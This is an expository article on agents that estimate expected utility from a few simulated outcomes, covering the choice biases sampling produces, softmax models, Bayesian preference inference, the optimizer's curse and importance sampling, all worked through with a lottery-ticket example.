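# Agents that estimate expected utility from a few simulated outcomes: what they choose and how to infer their preferences

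## Expected utility and the agent that estimates it by simulation

A sampling agent estimates the value of each option by simulating a few of its possible outcomes and averaging how good they are, then picks the option with the highest average. Cognitive scientists use such agents to model how people decide under uncertainty. The agents are also useful to researchers who try to infer what people value from their choices, because that inference requires some account of how people make mistakes. The idea belongs to the study of bounded rationality, a term Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon wanted to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have.

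### Expected utility

Simon's target, the perfectly rational agent, maximises expected utility. An outcome is one way in which a choice could turn out. Its probability measures how likely it is if the agent takes a given option, and its utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers it to the alternatives. The expected utility of an option A is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with each utility weighted by the probability of its outcome:

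EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o), summing over all outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has to carry it, which has utility 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unburdened if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking the umbrella therefore has expected utility 5 and leaving it has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

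The sizes of these utilities matter, not only their order. If the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the walker ranks the outcomes exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella now has expected utility 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which option is best.

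That freedom lets us choose convenient utilities for the example used from here on. The ticket is a bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 200 with probability 0.01. Declining it has utility 0. Buying it gives a net gain of 199 with probability 0.01 and a net loss of 1 with probability 0.99. Its expected utility is therefore 0.01 × 199 − 0.99 × 1 = +1, so a perfect maximiser always buys it.

### Why agents need a shortcut

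The sum takes a few seconds with two outcomes, but most real decisions have far more. When outcomes vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral, and Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu point out in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that in general nobody can compute it in practice. The number of possibilities also grows quickly in discrete cases. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines a robot that keeps track of just 50 independent yes-or-no propositions. These have 2^50 possible combinations of true and false, about 1.1 quadrillion, and in the general case the robot needs a probability and a utility for each. If the robot plans ten steps ahead and the world can be in any of 100 states at each step, there are 100^10 possible histories. Programmers reduce these numbers by assuming, for instance, that each state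 depends only on the one before it, but according to the textbook, exact maximisation is usually still infeasible under such assumptions.

None of this refutes expected utility as a standard, because the principle of maximising it specifies which act to choose and leaves open how the agent arrives at that act. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes this point in defence of habits and rules of thumb, which can lead to the best act without calculation. Simulation is another method, and a more general one, because it works in unfamiliar situations as long as the agent can imagine what might happen.

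### The sampling procedure

The basic method comes from statistics, where it goes by the name of Monte Carlo estimation. Someone who wants the average of a random quantity, and cannot calculate it, can draw independent samples of the quantity and average those, as *Monte Carlo, and Other Kinds of Stochastic Simulation* (2003) explains. Applied to a choice, it becomes a short procedure:

1. For each option, simulate n outcomes independently, so that each possible outcome comes up with the probability it would really have if the agent took that option.
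2. Find the utility of each simulated outcome and average the n utilities.
3. Choose the option with the largest average.

Each simulated outcome is a sample, and n is the number of samples. Step 1 draws outcomes with their true probabilities, which Lieder and colleagues call representative sampling. An agent could instead draw them from another distribution and correct for it afterwards. Lieder and colleagues assume that every simulation takes time, so stopping after a few samples may be resource-rational, meaning the best use of limited time and computation.

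Under representative sampling the estimates have two properties that sound reassuring. They are unbiased: if the agent repeated step 2 a great many times, its estimates of an option would average out to that option's true expected utility. This follows at once from the fact that every single sample has that same expectation. They also become more precise as n grows. Write σ for the standard deviation of the utility of one simulated outcome, that is, its typical distance from the mean. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n samples has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The typical error of the estimate, its standard error, is the square root of this:

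standard error = σ / √n.

Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. For the ticket, σ is about 19.9, while the expected gain is only 1. Ten samples give a standard error of about 6.3, and the agent would need 396 to reduce it to 1, the size of the expected gain.

### Unbiased estimates and skewed choices

An unbiased estimate is right on average but can still be far off each time. The lecture notes *Monte Carlo error I* illustrate this with a joke about a statistician who misses ten yards to the left, then ten yards to the right, and claims to have hit the target on average. A sampling agent's errors can also push its choices repeatedly in the same direction.

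Suppose the agent draws ten samples of the ticket before deciding. Almost everything depends on whether a win turns up among them.

| Wins among the ten samples | Probability | Estimated utility of the ticket | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | −1 | Decline |
| One | 9.1% | +19 | Buy |
| Two or more | 0.4% | +39 or higher | Buy |

The probability-weighted average of these estimates is +1, as unbiasedness requires. Yet the agent declines a favourable bet about nine times in ten. Its frequent small underestimates offset its rare huge overestimates in the average, but not in its choices, because an estimate of +19 leads to one purchase, just as an estimate of +0.1 would. The agent's choices therefore depend on the whole distribution of the estimates, which determines how often one estimate exceeds another.

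A second bet gains 21 or loses 19 on the toss of a fair coin. Its expected gain is again +1, and its standard deviation is 20, almost the same as the ticket's. With ten samples, the agent's estimate is positive whenever at least five of the simulated tosses are wins, which happens 62% of the time. The same agent therefore takes the coin bet 62% of the time and the ticket less than 10% of the time, although the two bets have the same expected gain and nearly the same standard deviation. The bets differ in the shape of their distributions, since the coin bet's outcomes lie evenly on both sides of the mean while the ticket's value comes almost entirely from one improbable prize.

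When the improbable outcome is a disaster, the skew is reversed and the agent becomes reckless. Lieder and colleagues use the example of Russian roulette, where surviving a round has probability 5/6 and a utility of +1, for the thrill, and dying has a utility of minus one billion. An agent that draws three representative samples has a 58% chance of seeing no deaths, in which case it plays. It would need 51 samples to refuse at least 99.99% of the time. Someone who saw only the choices might conclude that an agent that turns down lotteries is timid and one that plays roulette is indifferent to death, when both may have ordinary utilities and draw too few samples.

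### Softmax choice

Researchers who infer preferences usually model error in a simpler way. They suppose that the agent knows the expected utility of every option and then chooses with some randomness. The most common version is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann choice. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman use it in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), where the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility times a constant α:

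P(A) = exp(α · EU(A)) / Σ exp(α · EU(B)), summing over all available options B.

At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows towards infinity it approaches perfect maximisation. With two options the formula reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · [EU(A) − EU(B)])).

This expression depends on the options only through the difference between their expected utilities. Agents who follow it make many mistakes when two options are nearly equal in expected utility and few when one is much better, however the outcomes are distributed. Economists call the wider family Fechner models. Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic EU*, defines them by the condition P(a, b) = G(u(a) − u(b)), where G is a nondecreasing function. Softmax uses the logistic function for G, and the probit model uses the normal cumulative distribution function. In practice the two behave very similarly, as *Why AI Safety Requires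 Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes in defending its use of a probit likelihood.

A softmax model cannot match the sampling agent on both bets above. With α set to 0.5, it predicts a 62% chance of taking the coin bet, almost exactly the sampling agent's rate. It also predicts 62% for the ticket, which the sampling agent takes less than 10% of the time. Adjusting α does not help, because a softmax agent with any positive α takes a favourable bet more than half the time, while the sampling agent usually turns the ticket down.

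The two models also differ in how the scale of utility affects choices. Multiplying all utilities by ten doesn't change a sampling agent's choices, because all its averages grow by the same factor, but it makes a softmax agent with a fixed α much more consistent. An analyst can therefore infer only the product of α and the utilities from a softmax agent's choices. Heiss, writing on the closely related logit models in economics, concludes more generally that an analyst can infer utility differences from choices but not the scale of utility, and so has to fix the scale by convention.

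Softmax has one free parameter and a formula that is easy to evaluate, and it may be accurate enough for many purposes. But economists have criticized its assumption that choice probabilities depend only on the gap in expected utility, for reasons unrelated to sampling. Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, shows that in models of this family, a person with a higher estimated degree of risk aversion is not necessarily more likely to choose the safer option. He proposes a model in which the amount of noise varies with the choice at hand, and in one data set it explains and predicts choices at least as well as its rivals. Pan (2022), in *Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models*, had people make the same pairwise choices repeatedly and reports results that refute the Fechner hypothesis. These findings don't establish that people sample, but they weaken the case for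 treating softmax as a harmless default.

### Predicting choices and inferring utilities

Jern, Lucas and Kemp describe two uses for a model of choice in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*. An analyst can use the model to predict what a person, Alice, will choose when her preferences are known, or to infer her preferences from the choices she makes. The second task, preference inference, depends on the first, because the analyst must know what each candidate set of preferences would have led Alice to choose in order to judge which set best explains her choice.

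The Bayesian form of preference inference has three ingredients. The prior is the probability that the analyst gives to each candidate set of utilities before seeing any choices. The likelihood is the probability that the choice model assigns to the observed choices if a given candidate is correct. Multiplying the two for each candidate, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, yields the posterior, the analyst's probabilities after seeing the choices. The candidates can include more than utilities. Evans and colleagues infer a person's beliefs, noise level and susceptibility to temptation along with the utilities, and an analyst of sampling agents could add the sample count to the list. (The Future of Life Institute also lists a 2015 paper by Evans and co-authors on inferring the preferences of bounded agents.)

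Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm handles every case in a reasonable time, so the analyst, like the agent, often has to approximate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that approximate updating is still better than ignoring the uncertainty.

The choice of likelihood can reverse the conclusion about what an agent prefers. In one example from Evans and colleagues, an agent ends up at a donut shop on two occasions out of three and at a vegetarian café on the other. An analyst using a model with ordinary noise would infer that the agent prefers donuts. Their own model allows for agents who give in to temptations close at hand, and from the same three observations it assigns a modest probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues warn more generally that an analyst who treats a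 systematic bias as random noise may conclude that a person does not want something when the bias is what keeps them from choosing it.

Sampling error can mislead an analyst in the same way, as the ticket shows. Suppose the analyst initially considers two possibilities equally likely: Alice values the prize at 200, which makes the ticket worth +1 to her, or at 50, which makes it worth −0.5. Under softmax with α = 0.5, she would decline the ticket with probability 0.38 in the first case and 0.56 in the second. If she declines once, the posterior probability that she values the prize at 200 falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and after ten refusals it is below 0.02. Now suppose Alice is a sampling agent who draws ten samples each time. She declines whenever none of them is a win, which happens 90.4% of the time whether she values the prize at 200 or 50. An analyst who used the correct likelihood would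 therefore still assign probability 0.50 to each value after ten refusals.

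## Working out what a sampling agent will choose

Predicting what a sampling agent will choose means finding the probability that each option's average sampled utility is the highest. The calculation is short and exact for a bet with two outcomes, and a normal approximation is usually close for options with many moderate outcomes. Everything below assumes representative sampling; an agent that used importance sampling would make different errors.

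### The ticket and its mirror

Suppose the agent draws n samples of the ticket and k of them are wins. Each win pays 200 and every sample costs 1, so the average is 200k/n − 1, which is positive exactly when k is greater than n/200. The number of wins follows a binomial distribution:

P(k wins) = C(n, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n. As long as n is below 200, a single win makes the average positive, and the agent declines only if it sees no win at all. Hence

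P(buy) = 1 − 0.99^n, for n < 200.

With ten samples the agent buys 9.6% of the time, so it gains 0.096 per offer on average, where a perfect maximiser would gain 1. It needs 69 samples before it is as likely to buy as to decline. With one sample it buys 1% of the time, as often as the ticket wins. Psychologists call this probability matching, and Lieder and colleagues point out that an agent produces it by running a single simulation and acting whenever the result is positive.

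The same method works for any bet that gains g with probability p and otherwise loses l. The sample average is positive when the share of wins among the samples exceeds l/(g + l), the break-even share. For the ticket, the break-even share is 1/200, or 0.5%, and the true share of wins is 1%. An agent with ten samples can only observe shares of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, so it can never observe the true share.

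The seller of the ticket takes the mirror bet, gaining 1 for certain and paying out 200 with probability 0.01. Its expected utility is −1, so a perfect maximiser refuses it. For any set of samples, the mirror bet's average is the ticket's average with the sign reversed, so with ten samples the agent accepts 90.4% of the time. Compared with always refusing, it loses 0.904 per offer on average, the same amount that it forgoes as a buyer.

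Real disasters can be far less probable than this. Lieder and colleagues consider a risk, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, that has a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome worth minus one billion, while every other outcome is worth between −1 and 1. The expected utility is about −1,000. All n samples miss the disaster with probability (1 − 10^−6)^n, which falls to one half only at about 693,000 samples, so an agent with any realistic number of samples nearly always takes the risk. (The paper gives the probability of ignoring the disaster as 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^n, which is the probability of noticing it. Both probabilities equal one half at the same n, so the paper's figure of almost 700,000 samples is still right. An earlier version of the argument, in *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making* by Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths, gives 700 million,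 which is a thousand times too many.) An outcome with a small probability p has an even chance of appearing at least once in about 0.7/p samples, and a 95% chance in about 3/p.

### More samples can mean worse choices

As n grows, the agent's chance of buying the ticket rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern rather than climbing steadily towards 100%.

| Samples (n) | Wins needed to buy | Chance of buying |
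|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 63.4% |
| 199 | 1 | 86.5% |
| 201 | 2 | 59.8% |
| 399 | 2 | 90.9% |
| 401 | 3 | 76.5% |
| 601 | 4 | 85.1% |
| 1,001 | 6 | 93.4% |

With n = 199 samples, a single win brings in 200 against a total cost of 199, so one win is enough for the agent to buy. With n = 201, the agent needs two wins, which is about the expected number, and it often sees fewer. The two additional samples lower its chance of buying by 27 percentage points. Even an agent with 601 samples buys slightly less often than one with 199.

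With exactly 200 samples, a single win makes the average zero, the same as declining. The agent draws exactly one win 27% of the time, so its chance of buying is 60% if it breaks ties by declining and 87% if it breaks them by buying. Anyone who models such an agent has to specify how it breaks ties.

The effect also occurs without rare prizes, as in the earlier coin bet, which gains 21 or loses 19. With one sample, the agent accepts the bet half the time. With two samples, it needs only one win, because 21 exceeds 19, so it accepts 75% of the time. With three samples, it needs two wins, and the acceptance rate returns to 50%. These swings get smaller as n grows, because each sample moves the average by less.

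### Two uncertain options

Declining the ticket has a known utility of 0, but often both options are uncertain. Suppose the agent draws n samples of A and, independently, n samples of B. Its estimates have variances var_A/n and var_B/n, where var_A and var_B are the variances of a single sample. Because the estimates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, (var_A + var_B)/n. On average, the difference equals the true gap in expected utility, EU(A) − EU(B).

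By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent samples are approximately normal. The probability that the difference is positive, and that the agent therefore chooses A, is then approximately

P(A over B) ≈ Φ( gap × √n / √(var_A + var_B) ),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

Let A be better than B by 1, and let the outcomes of each have a standard deviation of 10. The denominator is √200, about 14.1. With one sample of each option, the agent chooses A with probability Φ(0.07), or 53%, barely better than a coin toss. With 100 samples the probability is 76%, and with 1,000 it is 99%. Solving the formula for n shows how many samples a given accuracy requires:

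n = z² × (var_A + var_B) / gap²,

where z is the value at which Φ reaches the desired probability. For 95% accuracy z is 1.645, and the agent needs about 541 samples of each option. If the gap were half as large it would need four times as many.

When the agent chooses wrongly, it loses the gap in expected utility between the options, so its average loss is the gap times the probability of a wrong choice. This is small when the options are nearly equal, because a wrong choice loses little, and when one is much better, because the agent rarely errs. The average loss peaks at about 0.17 × √((var_A + var_B)/n), when the gap is about three quarters of the standard error of the difference. In the example with 100 samples, the average loss is at most about 0.24, whatever the gap.

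Unlike softmax, the normal approximation also depends on the spread of the outcomes. If the gap stays at 1 and both standard deviations fall from 10 to 1, an agent that draws ten samples chooses A 99% of the time instead of 59%, because cutting the spread to a tenth helps as much as drawing a hundred times as many samples. A softmax agent with a fixed α would choose A equally often in both cases. If every pair of options in a data set had the same combined variance, the approximation would reduce to a probit model, and softmax with α set to about 1.7 × √n / √(var_A + var_B) would closely match it. With 100 samples, that α would be 1.2 for the widely spread options and 12 for the narrow ones, so no single α can fit both.

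The normal approximation fails when much of an option's value comes from rare, large outcomes. For the choice between buying the ticket and declining it, where the second variance is zero, it predicts that an agent with ten samples will buy 56% of the time. The true figure is 9.6%. The approximation gives 76% at both 199 and 201 samples, while the true figure drops from 86.5% to 59.8%. By 1,001 samples it is nearly right, giving 94.4% when the true figure is 93.4%. Statisticians often advise using the normal curve for a binomial count only when the expected number of rarer outcomes in the samples is at least five or ten, which means 500 to 1,000 samples for the ticket and at least five million for the one-in-a-million disaster.

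When the approximation is doubtful and the exact sum is too long to compute, an analyst can simulate the agent's whole procedure 10,000 times, drawing new samples each time, and count how often it picks each option. This estimates each choice probability to within about one percentage point.

### Independent and shared scenarios

So far the agent has simulated each option separately. Sometimes one event determines the outcomes of several options, and the agent's choice can then depend on whether it evaluates them all in the same simulated scenario.

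Suppose the same fair coin toss determines the outcomes of two options. Option A yields 10 on heads and 0 on tails, while option B yields 11 on heads and 1 on tails. B is better by 1 however the coin lands, so A is dominated. An agent that draws one independent sample of each option will still choose A a quarter of the time, when it samples heads for A and tails for B. An agent that simulates one toss and applies it to both options never chooses A.

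With independent draws, taking more samples makes this mistake more frequent at first. The agent chooses A 31% of the time with two samples of each option and 41% of the time with nine. Up to that point, one extra head for A outweighs B's advantage. From eleven samples on, A needs at least two more heads than B, so the error rate drops to 26% at eleven. With 100 samples of each option, it is about 7%.

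When the agent uses the same scenarios for both options, the variance in the normal approximation changes from var_A + var_B to var_A + var_B − 2 × cov(A, B), which is the variance of the difference between the options within a scenario. The covariance measures how far their outcomes rise and fall together. For the dominated pair, the variance of the difference is zero because the difference is always 1. Lieder and colleagues include this comparison in their definition of representative sampling, where the agent averages the gain from taking an action over not taking it.

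Sharing scenarios between two options makes choices worse when their outcomes move in opposite directions. Suppose C pays 11 on heads and nothing on tails, and D pays 10 on tails and nothing on heads. Anyone who prefers more to less should choose C, which offers the same chance of a larger prize. An agent that imagines one shared toss picks whichever option pays more on that toss, so it chooses D half the time. With one independent sample of each option, and ties settled at random, it chooses C 62.5% of the time. Sharing scenarios therefore protects the agent only against options that do worse in every scenario. It also makes no difference to the choice about the ticket, because declining has the same utility in every scenario.

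### Overestimating the chosen option

A sampling agent tends to overestimate the utility of whatever it chooses, even when it chooses well. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, in which consultants estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate, but the same mathematics applies to simulated outcomes.

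The simplest case has two equally good options with independent, normally distributed estimates. Let both have a true value of μ, and let s be the standard error of each estimate. The larger of any two numbers X and Y equals their midpoint plus half the distance between them:

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2.

The midpoint averages μ, so any overestimate comes from the second term. The difference X − Y is normal with mean zero and standard deviation √2 × s. Its average absolute value is √(2/π) times that standard deviation, or 2s/√π, and half of this is s/√π, or about 0.56s. The agent therefore overestimates the option it chooses by 0.56 standard errors on average, although neither estimate is biased. With a standard deviation of 10 and 100 samples of each option, s is 1 and the average overestimate is 0.56.

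*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) extends the result to any number of options and any unbiased estimates. The agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option. The chosen option's true value is at most as high as the best option's. The agent therefore overestimates the chosen option by at least as much as it overestimates the best one. Because the estimates are unbiased, the error for the best option is zero on average, so on average the agent does not underestimate the option it chooses.

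The overestimate grows with the number of options, because the highest of many estimates is more likely to contain a large error. Ben-Haim reproduces a table by Smith and Winkler that shows the overestimate for equally good options with normally distributed estimates. It is 0.85 standard errors with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a passage from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence that gives a figure of about 2 standard errors for thirty options.

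The overestimate shrinks when one option is clearly better, since the agent then usually chooses that option whatever the errors. For two options with normal estimates it is

overestimate = θ × φ(gap/θ),

where θ is the standard error of the difference between the estimates and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With a gap of 1 and standard deviations of 10, the agent overestimates its choice by 5.6 on average with one sample of each option, by 0.44 with 100 and by only 0.015 with 1,000. For three options whose true values are one standard error apart, Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, put the overestimate at 0.54 standard errors. Their original paper had given 0.22 because of an error in the simulation, and Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures. At a separation of three standard errors the corrected value is 0.07.

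The curse is weaker when the options' estimates share errors. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent picks it. If the errors always coincide, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time, and its average error is zero. Strategies for developing the same oil field, for example, share any error in the estimate of how much oil it holds. The curse is also weaker for a sampling agent that evaluates its options in the same scenarios, if their outcomes rise and fall together.

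The ticket illustrates the curse. An agent with ten samples buys it about 10% of the time, and when it does, its estimate averages 19.9 for a bet worth 1. With the mirror bet, the agent makes a smaller error more often. It accepts 90.4% of the time, each time expecting to gain 1 from a bet that loses 1 on average. Averaged over all offers, including those the agent declines, the overestimate is 1.8 for both bets.

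The inflated estimate does no harm beyond the choice itself unless the agent uses it again, for instance to decide how much to pay or whether to keep looking for something better. In plans with several steps, inflated estimates of later steps can also distort earlier choices.

### The pull towards noisy options

The curse affects choices most when some estimates are noisier than others. An example in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* uses boxes of gold coins. One box contains 50 coins and is labeled accurately. Nine others contain 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. In the commenter's draw, the highest label among the nine was 60, so anyone who trusted the labels would have taken a box of 45 coins instead of the box of 50. This kind of mistake is likely because, although a single noisy label exceeds 50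 only about 26% of the time, at least one of nine does so about 94% of the time.

With only two options and symmetric errors, the agent chooses the better one more than half the time, and noise only moves that probability closer to one half. When many options have noisy estimates, the agent can be more likely to choose the worst of them than a good option with an accurate estimate.

The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated this on a larger scale. A charity evaluator compares thirty interventions whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 50 for fifteen of the interventions and 200 for the other fifteen, the speculative ones. The two groups are equally good on average. In 93% of ten thousand runs, a speculative intervention had the highest estimate. Ignoring the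 speculative group would have saved nearly twice as many lives. A sampling agent's typical error is four times as large for options whose outcomes are four times as spread out, or for options it samples a sixteenth as many times.

This pull can reverse the agent's attitude to lotteries. If the ticket's prize is reduced from 200 to 50, buying it loses 0.5 on average. An agent that takes ten samples declines a single such ticket 90.4% of the time. But if it is offered thirty different tickets, each with its own draw, it buys one 95% of the time, because it is likely to simulate a win for at least one of them, and a single win in ten samples raises that ticket's estimate to +4. With 1,001 samples of each ticket, it buys one about 4% of the time.

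### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate with a degree of scepticism that depends on how noisy it is. The decision-maker starts with a prior distribution for the true values, uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimates, and chooses the option with the highest posterior mean. When both the true values and the errors are normal and independent across options, each revised estimate is a weighted average:

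revised estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean, with w = 1 / (1 + (s/τ)²).

Here s is the standard error of the estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true values around the prior mean. For a sampling agent, s² equals σ²/n, so w = n / (n + σ²/τ²). The prior has the same effect as σ²/τ² additional samples, all equal to the prior mean. If σ is 10 and τ is 1, that is 100 additional samples, so an agent that has drawn 100 samples should move its estimate halfway towards the prior mean.

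In titotal's simulation, w is 0.8 for the ordinary interventions and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative intervention has to score four times as high to rank equally. With the correction, the evaluator picked the better of the two groups' front-runners 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

If all options have the same prior mean and equally noisy estimates, the correction lowers the agent's expectations without changing their order, so the agent chooses exactly as before. The correction can improve choices when the options differ in prior mean or noise. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that choosing by posterior means leaves no disappointment on average and never yields worse choices on average than choosing by the raw estimates. The proof assumes that the prior matches the real distribution of values. If the prior is too flat, some of the overestimate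 remains.

That assumption is hard to satisfy in practice. Ben-Haim asks where the required distributions would come from, and titotal points out that an evaluator sees only the estimates, which mix real differences with errors. Smith and Winkler partly address this with a hierarchical prior, which uses the average of the estimates to help locate the prior mean. (A paper published a year later reached a similar hierarchical analysis, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of that paper's authors.) Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues study the same bias in large online experiments. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), they warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior when the same data are also used to select the winner. An analyst who overlooks errors that the options share will correct too much.

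Another remedy, which needs no prior, is to choose with one set of samples and estimate the winner's value from a fresh set. The estimate is unbiased because the fresh samples played no part in the selection. However, setting samples aside leaves fewer for choosing, which makes the choice less accurate. If the agent with 100 samples of each option in the earlier example sets half of them aside, its chance of choosing the better option drops from 76% to 69%. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds more generally that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker cares more about choosing well or about estimating the winner's value accurately.

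Neither remedy stops the agent from neglecting rare outcomes. Suppose the agent applies Smith and Winkler's formula to the ticket with a prior mean of 0 and τ = 1, although the agent's errors are far from normal. With ten samples, w is about 0.025. An estimate of +19 shrinks to +0.47, which is much closer to the truth, but an estimate of −1 shrinks to −0.025 and is still negative, so the agent buys exactly as often as before. With an estimate of −1, it would buy only if its prior already favoured such tickets, and the reason for buying would then be the prior rather than the samples.

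### How each departure changes with the sample count

| Departure from perfect maximisation | Cause | Effect of drawing more samples |
|---|---|---|
| Declining bets with rare large prizes, such as the ticket | Most small sets of samples contain no win | The chance of buying rises unevenly, from 9.6% at n = 10 to above 93% for every n over 1,000 |
| Accepting bets with rare large losses, such as the mirror bet | Most small sets of samples contain no loss | The chance of accepting falls unevenly, from 90.4% at n = 10 to below 7% for every n over 1,000 |
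| Sudden drops in accuracy | One more win becomes necessary to cover the cost | The drops recur (every 200 samples for the ticket) but get smaller |
| More mistakes when outcomes are widely spread | The standard error is proportional to the spread | The standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n |
| Choosing a dominated option | The agent imagines different scenarios for different options | In the coin example, errors rise from 25% at n = 1 to 41% at n = 9, then fall unevenly towards zero; with shared scenarios they never occur |
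| Overestimating the chosen option | The highest estimate tends to contain a positive error | For two equally good options, the overestimate is about 0.56σ/√n; with a gap between them it eventually falls much faster |
| Favouring options with noisy estimates when many compete | Larger errors produce more of the highest estimates | The pull fades once the errors are small compared with the true differences |

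## Which outcomes the agent simulates

Under representative sampling, the agent mostly simulates common outcomes, so it needs 51 samples to refuse Russian roulette 99.99% of the time and almost 700,000 for an even chance of simulating a one-in-a-million disaster. People make sensible decisions about such risks far more quickly, so Lieder and colleagues infer that brains probably sample in some other way. An agent that can't run more simulations can still change which outcomes it simulates. Each outcome contributes its probability times its utility to the expected utility, so overlooking a rare catastrophe can cause a much larger error than overlooking a common outcome that hardly matters.

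### Importance sampling

Importance sampling allows the agent to draw outcomes from a distribution q of its own choosing and to correct afterwards for the difference between q and the true probabilities p. Lieder and colleagues use the self-normalised version, which has three steps:

1. Draw n outcomes from q.
2. Give each sampled outcome the weight w = p/q, its true probability divided by the probability with which the agent simulates it.
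3. Multiply each sampled utility by its weight, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the weights.

estimate = Σ wᵢ · u(oᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, summing over the n samples.

Suppose an agent considering the ticket simulates winning and losing equally often. A win then has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a loss has weight 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If five of ten samples are wins, the weighted utilities add up to 5 × 0.02 × 199 − 5 × 1.98 × 1 = 10. The weights also add up to 10, so the estimate is +1, which is exactly the ticket's expected utility. The agent could not get this estimate from ten representative samples.

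The correction works poorly when n is small. With a single sample, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the estimate is the utility of the outcome the agent simulated. If the agent simulates the ticket's outcomes of 199 and −1 half the time each, its estimate averages 99 for a bet worth 1. With ten samples the average estimate is 1.74, and for large n the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

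The agent could remove the bias by dividing by n instead of the sum of the weights, but it would then need the exact values of p and q. When it divides by the sum of the weights, it needs to know each of them only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels. If the alternative has a known utility of 0, as declining the ticket does, both versions lead to the same choice, because they divide the same weighted sum by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign.

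### The distribution with the smallest variance

Representative sampling is the special case in which q equals p and every weight is 1. To find a better q, Lieder and colleagues start from the agent's expected squared error, which is the variance of its estimate plus the square of its bias. The squared bias shrinks with 1/n² and the variance only with 1/n, so with many samples the variance is nearly all that matters. It is approximately

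variance ≈ (1/n) × Σ [p(o)² / q(o)] × (u(o) − EU)², summing over all outcomes o.

Minimising this sum while requiring the values of q to add up to 1 gives the condition that p² × (u − EU)² / q² must be the same for every outcome. Taking square roots yields

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − EU|.

The agent should therefore simulate each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by the distance between its utility and the expected utility. Winning the ticket has a utility of 199, which is 198 away from the expected utility of 1. Losing has a utility of −1, which is 2 away. Since 0.01 × 198 and 0.99 × 2 both equal 1.98, the agent should imagine winning in half of its simulations.

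The same is true of every gamble with two outcomes. Suppose a gamble yields utility a with probability p and utility b otherwise. Its expected utility is pa + (1 − p)b, which is (1 − p) × |a − b| from a and p × |a − b| from b. Multiplying each distance by the probability of its outcome gives p(1 − p) × |a − b| in both cases. The rarer outcome is farther from the expected utility, and the greater distance exactly offsets its lower probability.

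An agent that samples the ticket this way buys it when the simulated wins outweigh the losses. With ten samples, k of them wins, this means 3.98k > 1.98 × (10 − k), so the agent needs at least four wins. Each sample is equally likely to be a win or a loss, so the agent buys the ticket 83% of the time instead of 9.6%. It accepts the mirror bet only when it simulates three or fewer disasters, so it accepts 17% of the time instead of 90%. With 24 samples it buys the ticket 97% of the time, more often than it would with 1,001 representative samples. Its accuracy still doesn't rise steadily with the number of samples. With three samples one win is just enough and the agent buys 87.5% of the time, but with four it needs two wins and buys 69% of the time.

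With ten samples, the root-mean-square error of the estimate is 6.6, slightly worse than the 6.3 of representative sampling. Once in 1,024 decisions, all ten samples are wins and the estimate is 199, which accounts for most of the mean squared error. The large-sample variance formula does not account for this case and predicts a standard error of about 1.3. The agent still chooses better than it would with representative sampling, because it rarely overlooks either outcome and a huge overestimate does no harm when buying is the right choice. With twenty samples, the root-mean-square error is 1.2, against 4.4 for representative sampling.

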